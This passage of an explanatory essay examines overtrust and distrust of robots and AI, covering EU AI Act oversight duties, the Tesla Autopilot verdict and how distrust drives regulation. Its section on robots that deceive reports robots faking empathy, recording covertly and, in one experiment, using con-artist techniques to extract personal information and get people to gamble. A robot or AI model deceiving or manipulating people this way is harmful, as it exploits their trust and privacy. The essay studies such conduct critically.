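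A workshop like this can show what worries a mixed group of specialists and raise questions that a single discipline would miss. At least four of the eleven authors worked in law faculties or legal research centres, according to the affiliations in Aroyo and colleagues' paper. This may be why a paper in a robotics journal discusses liability at such length.

The 2021 agenda can't show how common overtrust is, or whether its six topics matter more than others. People who sign up for a workshop on overtrust already think it is a problem. Aroyo and colleagues report no vote on the topics and no check of the list with a second group, and they say the list is not exhaustive. They mention algorithm aversion only in passing, so a regulator who worked from the agenda alone would try to reduce trust in machines without asking where people already trust them too little.

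### What counts as overtrust

Psychologists, engineers and lawyers use the word "overtrust" differently, which makes their findings hard to compare. The workshop participants agreed that people overtrust a system when they expect it to do more than it can.

The workshop's definition is simple, but unlike Wagner's it leaves out how much harm a failure could do. Under this definition, the parent who misjudges only how badly a faulty exoskeleton could hurt her child does not overtrust the device. Aroyo and colleagues also quote a definition that covers people who take more risks because they believe a robot will limit the harm. That describes a driver who looks away from the road because he expects the car to brake.

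Researchers have not settled on one definition since. Even for over-reliance, which is easier to observe, Raees and Papangelis found that experimenters disagreed about which trials to count. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 refers to automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The Act does not use the word "overtrust". An inspector could measure such reliance without finding out what anyone believed. But the Act does not define how much reliance is too much, and Guo and colleagues showed that this depends on what the person could have worked out.

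### Robots that deceive

Aroyo and colleagues wanted researchers to study how deception leads people to overtrust robots. They borrow three categories from the philosopher John Danaher:

| Form of deception | What it misleads people about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External | Something other than the robot | A false weather forecast |
| Superficial state | An ability or feeling that the robot lacks | A care robot that seems to feel empathy |
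| Hidden state | An ability that the robot has | A robot that turns its head away while another camera keeps recording |

Superficial state deception leads most directly to overtrust, because people overestimate what the robot can do. The staged fire at Georgia Tech involved some of this deception, since a hidden researcher was steering a robot that seemed to find its own way. Aroyo and colleagues warn that experimenters who secretly control robots may make people think robots are more capable than they are. In hidden state deception, people underestimate the robot's abilities but may still overtrust it with their privacy.

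Aroyo and colleagues judge deception by its effect on the person, whatever the designer intended. A designer might give a robot moving eyes just to make it easier to work with, and users might then assume that it sees whatever it faces. The researchers don't think all such deception is bad, and they suggest that some could even reduce overtrust. But in an earlier experiment that Aroyo helped to run, a robot using con artists' techniques got participants to disclose sensitive personal information, follow its suggestions and gamble money.

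Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Neither rule does much about ordinary overtrust. The designer who added moving eyes did not intend to manipulate anyone, and someone who knows that a robot is a machine may still overestimate what it can see.

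### Whether human likeness makes overtrust worse

A robot that speaks, gestures and makes eye contact may seem to understand people and wish them well. Some researchers have therefore advised designers to avoid human-like features, but Aroyo and colleagues think this advice is too simple. People also overtrust machines because they believe machines are objective and don't make mistakes. Someone who believes this might trust a more human-like robot less, because she expects people to err. A robot that makes eye contact could also direct her attention to something useful, such as an exit sign, but she might start to credit it with good intentions.

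Aroyo and colleagues support their counterargument with *Almost Human*, a 2016 paper by Ewart de Visser and colleagues. Participants received advice from a computer, a human-like avatar or a person, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the adviser was more human-like. Aroyo and colleagues infer that human likeness can lower people's initial expectations of a robot and change how they react to its errors. But the advice was getting worse, so people who trusted it for longer were making a mistake. Human likeness may therefore reduce overtrust at first but prolong it once a machine starts to fail.

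More recent experiments with language models have also had mixed results. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated language model. People who both heard and read its answers thought it more human-like and rated its information as more accurate, although a voice is not evidence of accuracy.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But...*, tested a human-like trait that signals fallibility. They asked 404 people medical questions and let most of them see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

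Speaking aloud and saying "I" are both human traits, but speaking aloud made people think better of the system, while saying "I" made them more careful. How human a machine seems may matter less than whether its human features draw attention to its limits. Neither experiment used a robot with a body, so the question Aroyo and colleagues asked about robots remains open. To answer it, researchers would need to vary a robot's appearance and reliability in the same experiment and count how often people follow its advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

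### Who has to prevent overtrust

Aroyo and colleagues use "ecosystem" to mean a robot's maker, the companies that supply its parts and data, the organisation that uses it and the institutions that oversee them. A patient may trust a hospital robot because she trusts the hospital and assumes that somebody there has tested it. If she distrusts the health system, she may distrust the robot too. Aroyo and colleagues argue that we need to map the roles in this ecosystem before we can decide who should answer for a failure.

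The AI Act draws such a map for systems it classes as high-risk, a group that includes AI used in hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. It gives duties to the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

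Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk system that recommends treatments. The company that developed the system must make it possible to spot errors, and the hospital must choose a suitable person to look for them and give that person enough time and authority to act. A doctor on the staff has no separate duty under either article, though her employer and her profession will impose duties of their own.

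Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of either article. A type of system already on the market when the rules take effect may stay on sale without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

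The same regulation removed machinery, which includes many robots, from the direct scope of these rules. By August 2028, the Commission must add matching design requirements, including those on human oversight, to the EU's separate machinery law. The list of provisions it must carry over does not include Article 26. The maker of a warehouse robot will therefore have to design it for human oversight, but the AI Act won't require the warehouse owner to assign a competent overseer. Cars likewise fall under their own safety rules.

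| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Make clear that people are dealing with AI (Article 50) | Providers | Applies since August 2026 |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
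| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates as Article 14 |
| Design machinery for human oversight | Makers of machinery with high-risk AI | Commission must write the rules, to apply by August 2028 |

### Whether people can do the overseeing

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight that rules like Article 14 require. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations and warnings do little to help. Green thinks such policies are worse than useless, because a government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a person checks its output, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

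Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports him. For example, telling Skitka's students to verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference. Article 14 relies on a similar measure, requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question whether requiring awareness is enough. They point out that automation bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it, and that a law focused on providers doesn't deal adequately with either.

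For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 goes further and requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each checker would wrongly confirm 40 percent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 16 percent of them. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 40 percent. Skitka's pairs, who watched one display together, made as many errors as people working alone, so the requirement to check separately is probably the most valuable part of this rule.

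Sterz and colleagues (2024) are less pessimistic than Green. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that oversight can work if the overseer has enough power over the system, enough information about the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. An experienced doctor with time to examine the patient may meet all four conditions, while a tired reviewer with 20 seconds per case and a manager who dislikes delays fails at least two. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled partly fit this view, since adding a person improved on the machine alone when the person was better at the task than the machine.

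Oversight can also be useful even if overseers miss most subtle errors. They may still notice when a system has failed completely and switch it off, and people harmed by a decision have somebody to appeal to.

These replies show that oversight sometimes works, which is compatible with Green's proposal. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review both before the system goes into use. This is reasonable because the test is fairly cheap. A hospital could plant known errors among a system's recommendations, with safeguards for patients, and count how many its staff catch. If they catch 10 percent, the hospital shouldn't rely on them as a safeguard, however well it has trained them. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and regulators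 could ask for this kind of evidence when they enforce it.

### Drivers who trust the car too much

A driver overseeing an automated system may have only seconds to act. Most driver-assistance systems on sale are Level 2, meaning the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over.

Suppose an attentive driver misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and the car alone misses 1 in 100. If their misses are independent and the driver stays attentive, only 1 hazard in 100,000 gets past both. But if the assistance leads him to look away half the time, about 5 in 1,000 get past both, five times as many as he would miss driving attentively without it. On these numbers, the assistance makes him safer only if he looks away less than about 10 percent of the time.

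Aroyo and colleagues ask who should pay when such a driver crashes. Under ordinary fault-based liability, the driver usually pays, because traffic law requires him to stay in control. In Belgium, for example, drivers must be able to perform the necessary manoeuvres at all times. Aroyo and colleagues object that, given research on attention, it is unrealistic to expect a driver to take over within a fraction of a second, and that requiring constant attention removes much of the benefit of automation. They argue that if we want people to use self-driving cars, the law must eventually let them trust the car without being liable for its errors, so that an insurer, operator or manufacturer pays instead.

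Product liability may also give manufacturers a reason not to encourage overtrust. Under EU law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is "entitled to expect", whether or not the maker was careless. Aroyo and colleagues point out that by advertising a system as safe and trustworthy, a manufacturer may raise what the public is entitled to expect and so increase its own liability. But the test covers only what people may reasonably expect, so it doesn't protect a driver who believes without any basis that his car can travel on water.

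The EU has since revised its Product Liability Directive. The new version covers software as well as physical goods and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Three of its rules matter for overtrust. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and the preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable, including a machine operator's lapses of concentration. The preamble also states that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. And if a manufacturer fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made it easier to sue over AI under fault-based rules.

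### The verdict against Tesla

An American case shows how a court dealt with these arguments. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

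Most of the facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never braked. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for such roads, and the two sides disagreed about whether this had also disabled the emergency brakes. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

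McGee testified that he had "trusted the technology too much", according to Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025). He didn't think the car could drive itself, and he knew that he was responsible for it at all times and that it wouldn't stop at stop signs. But he thought it would brake for a parked car. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked specificity.

He gave this testimony after the crash, when he had an obvious reason to shift some of the blame to the car. The car's records are better evidence of how he used Autopilot. In three months, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving, many less than ten minutes apart. After a strikeout, he frequently pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and kept using Autopilot. He had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings on the trip that ended in the crash.

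It is still hard to prove that overtrust caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Tesla's lawyer argued that McGee had driven through the intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing, so the dropped phone was the only cause. But a long run of safe trips also leads people to stop checking.

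Both sides agreed that McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in its last five seconds. But Tesla had recorded his misuse of Autopilot over the previous three months without significantly restricting his use of it. Tesla also let drivers turn on Autopilot on roads like this one, although the manual warned that Autosteer, the steering function, was only for highways and limited-access roads. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the plaintiffs, said that drivers had trouble accessing the manual and that other carmakers already blocked such systems on unsuitable roads (Insurance Journal, 2025).

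In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. Tesla argued that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce its total to $172 million. The plaintiffs replied that the limit is three times the whole compensation, or $387 million, which would leave the award unchanged.

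Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, as Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) listed the appeal as pending.

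The strongest outside case for Tesla comes from business groups. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber argues that these were not standard in 2019, so ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make cars stop for no reason and cause other crashes, and that large verdicts will discourage companies from offering safety technology at all.

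The point about false braking is serious, because a feature that prevents one kind of crash may cause another. The argument about buyers' expectations is weaker. Florida's test is whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a reasonably foreseeable way. Someone who has never heard of a driver-monitoring camera may still expect a car not to hit an SUV it has detected. Tesla's better answer is that an ordinary consumer wouldn't expect this while pressing the accelerator.

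European law would probably have treated the victims differently. Under the revised directive, as under the old one, a third party's fault does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim of a defective product. If a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the whole compensation and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. The rule on disclosure might also have mattered, because Tesla denied having important crash data until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs found it. Tesla called the denial an honest mistake.

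Aroyo and colleagues describe liability as a way to build trust, because victims get compensation and companies know what they may have to pay for. They also call for more research on whether liability makes anyone more careful. Tesla has greatly improved its technology since 2019, but a verdict in 2025 can't have caused most of that. The Chamber's claim that liability will stop companies from developing safer cars is also an untested prediction.

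### Teaching people when not to trust a machine

Aroyo and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognise when they trust machines too much. They ask whether passengers in autonomous vehicles should have to pass a test on what the vehicle can do, and they propose that user manuals treat overtrust as a safety risk.

From February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 4*. Since late July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, and they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The EU said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

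*AI literacy*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains what is still expected of companies. They don't need standard courses, certificates or an AI officer, but they should take account of what their staff already know and of the risks of the systems they use. It recommends keeping records, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. A company could probably comply by running a well-documented course, even if its staff still followed wrong advice as often as before.

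Training had only a limited effect in the experiments described earlier, and general knowledge of AI may make people overconfident. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), participants solved problems from the American law school admission test with help from an AI system. They overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI judged their own performance less accurately. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a course on AI would make people judge their performance less accurately.

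McGee already knew most of what a general course would have taught him, including that the car couldn't drive itself and that he had to watch the road. A course would have needed to show him the exact situation in which the car would not brake, preferably by letting him experience it on a test track. Even then, he might have reached for his phone. Blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have required him to remember a lesson, but the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that it wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating.

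Aroyo and colleagues also want legislators and judges to learn how these systems work. They fear that lawmakers who don't understand a technology will either regulate it so heavily that they discourage innovation or so lightly that the public stops trusting it.

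## How distrust of a technology leads to regulation

Legal scholars have mostly asked why new technologies need new rules. In *How Distrust is Driving Artificial Intelligence Regulation in the European Union*, Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and Mayer (2024) ask what first makes politicians consider whether a technology needs new rules, and answer that distrust is one of the main causes. They too distinguish distrust from a lack of trust.

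### Five phases

Guitton and colleagues divide the process into five phases:

1. *Laissez-faire.* People develop and use the technology, and politicians pay it little attention.
2. *Awareness.* The public starts to notice and discuss its effects, and authorities apply existing rules to it.
3. *Politicisation.* Politicians decide that it poses risks that may need new rules.
4. *Regulation.* Legislators and lobbyists argue over what the rules will say.
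5. *Cool-off.* Authorities apply and enforce the rules.

They think the step from awareness to politicisation matters most, because very few technologies that reach the political agenda go back to being ignored. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so a technology that gets a debate or a bill has already displaced other subjects. After that, some people will keep demanding a decision even if legislators take years to reach one.

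The model is hard to refute because Guitton and colleagues count permissive rules as regulation and don't accept a long delay as evidence that regulation isn't happening. The model therefore predicts that politicians will deal with a technology, but not whether they will restrict it or how soon.

Guitton and colleagues suppose that distrust lay behind early laws restricting cars. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required at least three people to operate a self-propelled vehicle on public roads, one of them walking at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The Swiss canton of Graubünden banned cars from 1900 to 1925. But people in Graubünden also saw cars as a threat to the horse-drawn carriage, and a government that wants to protect carriage drivers may ban cars even if it believes they are safe.

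### Aircraft, crops and false news

The early aviation industry asked for regulation because people distrusted flying. Flying was a dangerous hobby until the mid-1910s. In the United States, the lack of federal rules made the public reluctant to fly and investors reluctant to fund aviation, according to a history that Guitton and colleagues quote. The industry lobbied for regulation so that it could grow, and Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. France had passed a similar law two years earlier, which took up just over five pages and covered matters such as pilots' licences, minimum flying heights and stunts over cities.

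Aviation companies lobbied for regulation because distrust was costing them money. Passengers who distrusted aircraft could take the train, so the companies had to win them over. The same amount of distrust might not lead an industry to lobby for regulation if people couldn't avoid its technology or used it anyway.

Europeans came to distrust genetically modified crops before any known case of the crops harming someone's health. Campaign groups led protests in Europe, while American farmers took up the crops. Critics called Monsanto, the American company that dominated the market, arrogant and aggressive. The French farmers' union Confédération Paysanne turned an argument about health and the environment into one about industrial control of farming. Campaigners also accused companies of secretly paying for supposedly independent research. In Lee and See's terms, much of this distrust concerned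 the companies' purpose rather than the crops' performance.

The dates don't fit the argument well. Guitton and colleagues place the distrust of American companies in the mid-1990s, but the EU adopted its first directive on releasing modified organisms in April 1990, following a resolution by member states in 1986. The distrust may still help to explain why the EU replaced that 14-page directive with a 38-page one in 2001.

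Governments became more willing to regulate online disinformation after it had harmed politicians. In the early 2010s, the common view in the United States and the EU was that regulation would limit individual rights, and in 2015 the EU settled for a service to counter propaganda. Russian bots targeted Emmanuel Macron during the 2017 French presidential campaign, and in 2018 his government introduced a law that gives judges 48 hours to rule on complaints about false information. In 2019 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, struggled to get a doctored video of herself taken down, and in 2020 the EU proposed its Digital Services Act. Guitton and colleagues link these laws to distrust. But politicians may have acted partly because they were the victims, which they could have done even if the public had trusted social media completely.

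### From AlphaGo to the AI Act

Newspapers wrote about AI for years before governments did much about it. In 2014 the BBC reported Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind, but Guitton and colleagues found little sign of AI on the political agenda until 2016. They trace its route to the EU's AI Act through these events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats a leading player of the board game Go, years before experts expected it. Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it is posting offensive messages. |
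| April 2016 | Google's chief executive announces that the company will be "AI first". |
| May 2016 | The White House announces work to prepare for AI. |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes a strategic plan for AI research. |
| May 2017 | A European Commission review of digital policy mentions AI only in passing. |
| July 2017 | China publishes its first AI strategy. |
| October 2017 | The European Council asks the Commission to act, citing "a sense of urgency". |
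| March 2018 | The Commission calls for experts to advise it. |
| April 2018 | The Commission publishes an AI strategy. |
| June 2018 | The expert group is ready to start work. |
| April 2019 | The experts publish their first report. |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act. |

Guitton and colleagues find two motives in the European documents. One is fear of falling behind. The 2018 strategy warned that Europe could lose out on the benefits of AI, suffer a brain drain and end up buying technology developed elsewhere. The other is fear of what AI might do next, which they infer largely from how often officials wrote about trust. The word appears seven times in the 19-page strategy (about 0.4 times per page) and 145 times in the 41-page expert report a year later (about 3.5 times per page). Guitton and colleagues reason that if trust has to be "built", people probably distrust the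 technology.

In reasoning this way, they overlook their own distinction between distrust and a lack of trust. Officials might want to build trust in AI because most people have no opinion of it yet. The count is also weak evidence, because many of the 145 occurrences probably repeat the phrase in the report's title, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

Officials also had a commercial reason to talk about trust. The Regulatory Review describes the proposed Act as an attempt to increase trust so that more people would use AI. When Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's digital chief, launched the proposal, she called trust "a must, not a nice-to-have", as quoted in Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022). Such statements may reflect a wish to promote AI rather than a response to public distrust. Opinion surveys from 2016 to 2018 would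 be better evidence of distrust, but Guitton and colleagues rely on official documents and press coverage.

### Self-checkouts

To find out whether distrust causes politicisation, Guitton and colleagues looked for a technology that people don't distrust and politicians have ignored. This was difficult, since even video recorders had led to copyright disputes, but they settled on self-checkouts in shops. Like AI, self-checkouts automate human work, originated in the 1960s and spread mainly after 2010. They could also cause problems that the EU can regulate, such as thefts that endanger staff, sales of alcohol to minors, and false accusations of stealing. Yet Guitton and colleagues found no calls for new EU rules.

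Guitton and colleagues infer from the growing use of self-checkouts, and from studies of customer satisfaction and acceptance, that shoppers don't distrust the machines. Use is poor evidence of trust, since some people in Robinette's bonus maze kept following a robot they distrusted. If growing use showed a lack of distrust, the growing use of AI would show that nobody distrusts it. The studies of customers are better evidence, but one covered only Estonia, and Guitton and colleagues also cite a BBC article titled "The unpopular rise of self-checkouts".

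Even if shoppers do trust self-checkouts, the low stakes could explain both their trust and the lack of rules. A faulty self-checkout might charge a shopper twice for milk, a mistake she can see on her receipt. She has little reason to distrust the machine and politicians have little reason to regulate it, so we would expect neither distrust nor rules even if distrust had no influence on politicians.

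A better comparison would hold the stakes constant. Genetically modified crops nearly allow this, because they posed much the same risks in Europe and the United States but met far more opposition in Europe. European politicians then fought over the crops for years, as Guitton and colleagues' theory would predict. But the leading company was American, so American politicians also had a commercial reason to welcome the crops.

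### Distrust as one part of a cause

Guitton and colleagues argue that distrust can make politicians take up a technology, but only in combination with other factors. They call it an *INUS condition*: an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result.

They explain this with a house fire. Suppose that faulty wiring produces a spark. The spark is insufficient, because a fire also needs oxygen and something flammable. With those two, it is sufficient. The spark is a necessary part of this combination, since the oxygen and the flammable material wouldn't have caught fire without it. But the combination is unnecessary, because somebody could have started a fire with a match instead:

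fire = (faulty wiring and fuel and oxygen) or (lit match and fuel and oxygen)

Distrust would lead to politicisation only in combination with other conditions. It might do so when a politician can also win votes by taking up the issue, for example. A different combination of conditions could have the same effect without any distrust. Guitton and colleagues think that all four of the politicised technologies they discuss also raised fears of displacing workers, although they don't identify any jobs threatened by disinformation.

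One of their tables contradicts this account by listing both distrust and the fear of displacing workers as "unnecessary but sufficient". The text calls distrust insufficient, which is more plausible. Self-checkouts threaten cashiers' jobs but have not become a political issue, so a threat to jobs doesn't seem sufficient. Hawking's warning in 2014 reached a large audience but didn't get governments to act, which suggests that frightening predictions aren't sufficient either.

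Guitton and colleagues say that distrust makes politicisation more likely but doesn't guarantee it, that politicisation can happen without distrust, and that they have not listed every possible cause. They also concede that their method can't rule out a common cause of both distrust and politicisation.

Guitton and colleagues' choice of cases is also a problem, because politicians had already taken up four of the five technologies. Suppose that people distrust 80 out of 100 new technologies, and that politicians take up 16 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20. Distrust makes no difference here, since politicians take up a fifth of each group. But someone who picked four technologies at random from the 20 that politicians took up would have a 38 percent chance of finding that people distrusted all four. To learn whether distrust matters, we would also need to count the distrusted technologies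 that politicians ignored, and Guitton and colleagues don't describe any.

### Public trust in AI in 2025 and 2026

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say it was developing too quickly (76 percent versus 54 percent).

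*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five random-sample US surveys and finds more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center, 52 percent of people were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. The ratio was more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Question wording affects the size of the gap, because many people choose a middle answer if they can.

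People can worry about a technology without distrusting it. A truck driver, for example, may worry about AI because she expects it to drive well enough to replace her. Survey questions about technology companies come closer to measuring distrust. Ludwig (2026) reports in *Key finding* that in November 2026, 33 percent of US adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's interest, the lowest figure for any group Pew asked about.

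*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), by Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin of the University of Southern California, connects distrust with demand for rules. In their October survey of 2,980 people, 71 percent did not trust big technology companies at all to develop data centres in society's best interest. The survey also found that 78 percent thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, and 76 percent thought the same about AI. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation, but don't report in the article how much more often distrustful people wanted it. The two majorities on data centres don't show a link by themselves, because 55 percent of people would hold both views even if the views were unrelated.

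Americans don't have much faith in regulators either. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent felt the same about companies developing it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats had become more sceptical of the government's ability than Republicans, so the answers may partly reflect who is in power. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

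This doesn't seem to have reduced support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, while 12 percent wanted less. People were most willing to trust independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate it.

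Opinion of AI is more favourable elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes high levels of worry in Western countries. People can also feel positive about AI and still expect job losses. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Silver, Wike and colleagues, 2026), which covers another survey of 37 countries, reports widespread pessimism about employment.

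People also trust some regulators more than others. Across 25 countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

These surveys were done too late to show that distrust put AI on the political agenda, because politicians were already debating it and may have made the public more distrustful. Guitton and colleagues accept that political debate can amplify the fears that prompted it. A fairer test would measure distrust in many countries before politicians start debating a technology, then track which countries propose rules first.

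### Whether recent lawmaking fits the model

AI has become a political issue in the United States. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that data centres featured prominently in major midterm races, and that even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. This resembles aviation in the 1920s, except that the aviation industry needed rules to attract customers, while AI companies already have plenty of customers. President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks it would give China an advantage. A similar fear of falling behind helped put AI on the EU's agenda, so this fear can lead politicians to put a technology on the agenda and then to resist restricting it.

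In *Great (public) expectations*, Imogen Parker (2025) writes that major insurers want to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, and that many British police forces have lacked the confidence to use newer biometric technology without clear rules. The public might also welcome rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72 percent of people in the UK said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent in the previous survey.

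But in Britain distrust has not been enough to produce a law quickly. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models before it won the 2024 election. By December 2025 it had not proposed a bill, and the technology secretary had ruled out a single broad one. In a poll that Parker describes, 89 percent of people said it was important to regulate AI independently, and 51 percent did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest. The manifesto promise shows that AI had reached the politicisation phase, so the delay is compatible with the model, but the model is little help in predicting when a law will follow.

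The EU has loosened its AI rules despite public support for strict ones. In a 2026 survey, 80 percent of Europeans wanted AI to be carefully regulated for safety even if this constrained developers, and 15 percent wanted as few restrictions as possible, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). The survey came out a day after the European Parliament approved the delays to the AI Act described in the previous section. The same changes banned AI tools that create fake nude images of people, so the EU has not stopped regulating AI. But if distrust were still the main influence on lawmakers, we would expect them to enforce the existing rules sooner, not delay many of them.

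## When distrust is a good reason to regulate

Legislators who act on public distrust of a technology may protect people from a bad machine or deprive them of a good one. Some legal scholars think distrust of machines is mainly a bias that lawmakers should resist. Others think it often shows that something is wrong with a machine or with the organisation behind it.

### Distrust as a costly bias

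In *Robophobia*, Woods uses the word to mean a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. He argues that lawmakers should ask whether a machine does a job better than the people who do it now, rather than whether it has flaws. One of his examples is Arizona, where the governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Crashes involving human drivers killed 1,010 people in Arizona in 2018, but the governor changed no policies in response.

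These numbers aren't comparable, because people drove far more miles than the test cars. Suppose that human drivers kill one person per 100 million miles and that the test cars had driven 3 million miles. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, they had only a 3 percent chance of killing anyone over that distance. A single death is weak evidence, but it suggested that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, so the governor had some reason to stop the tests.

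Woods also cites Tesla's report of one crash per 3.34 million miles with Autopilot, its driver-assistance technology, turned on, compared with one per 492,000 miles for US driving in general. But these are old figures that Tesla compiled about its own cars. They can't show that the cars drove more safely than people would have on the same roads, because Autopilot's steering was meant for highways, where driving is simpler, and a person was supposed to be supervising it.

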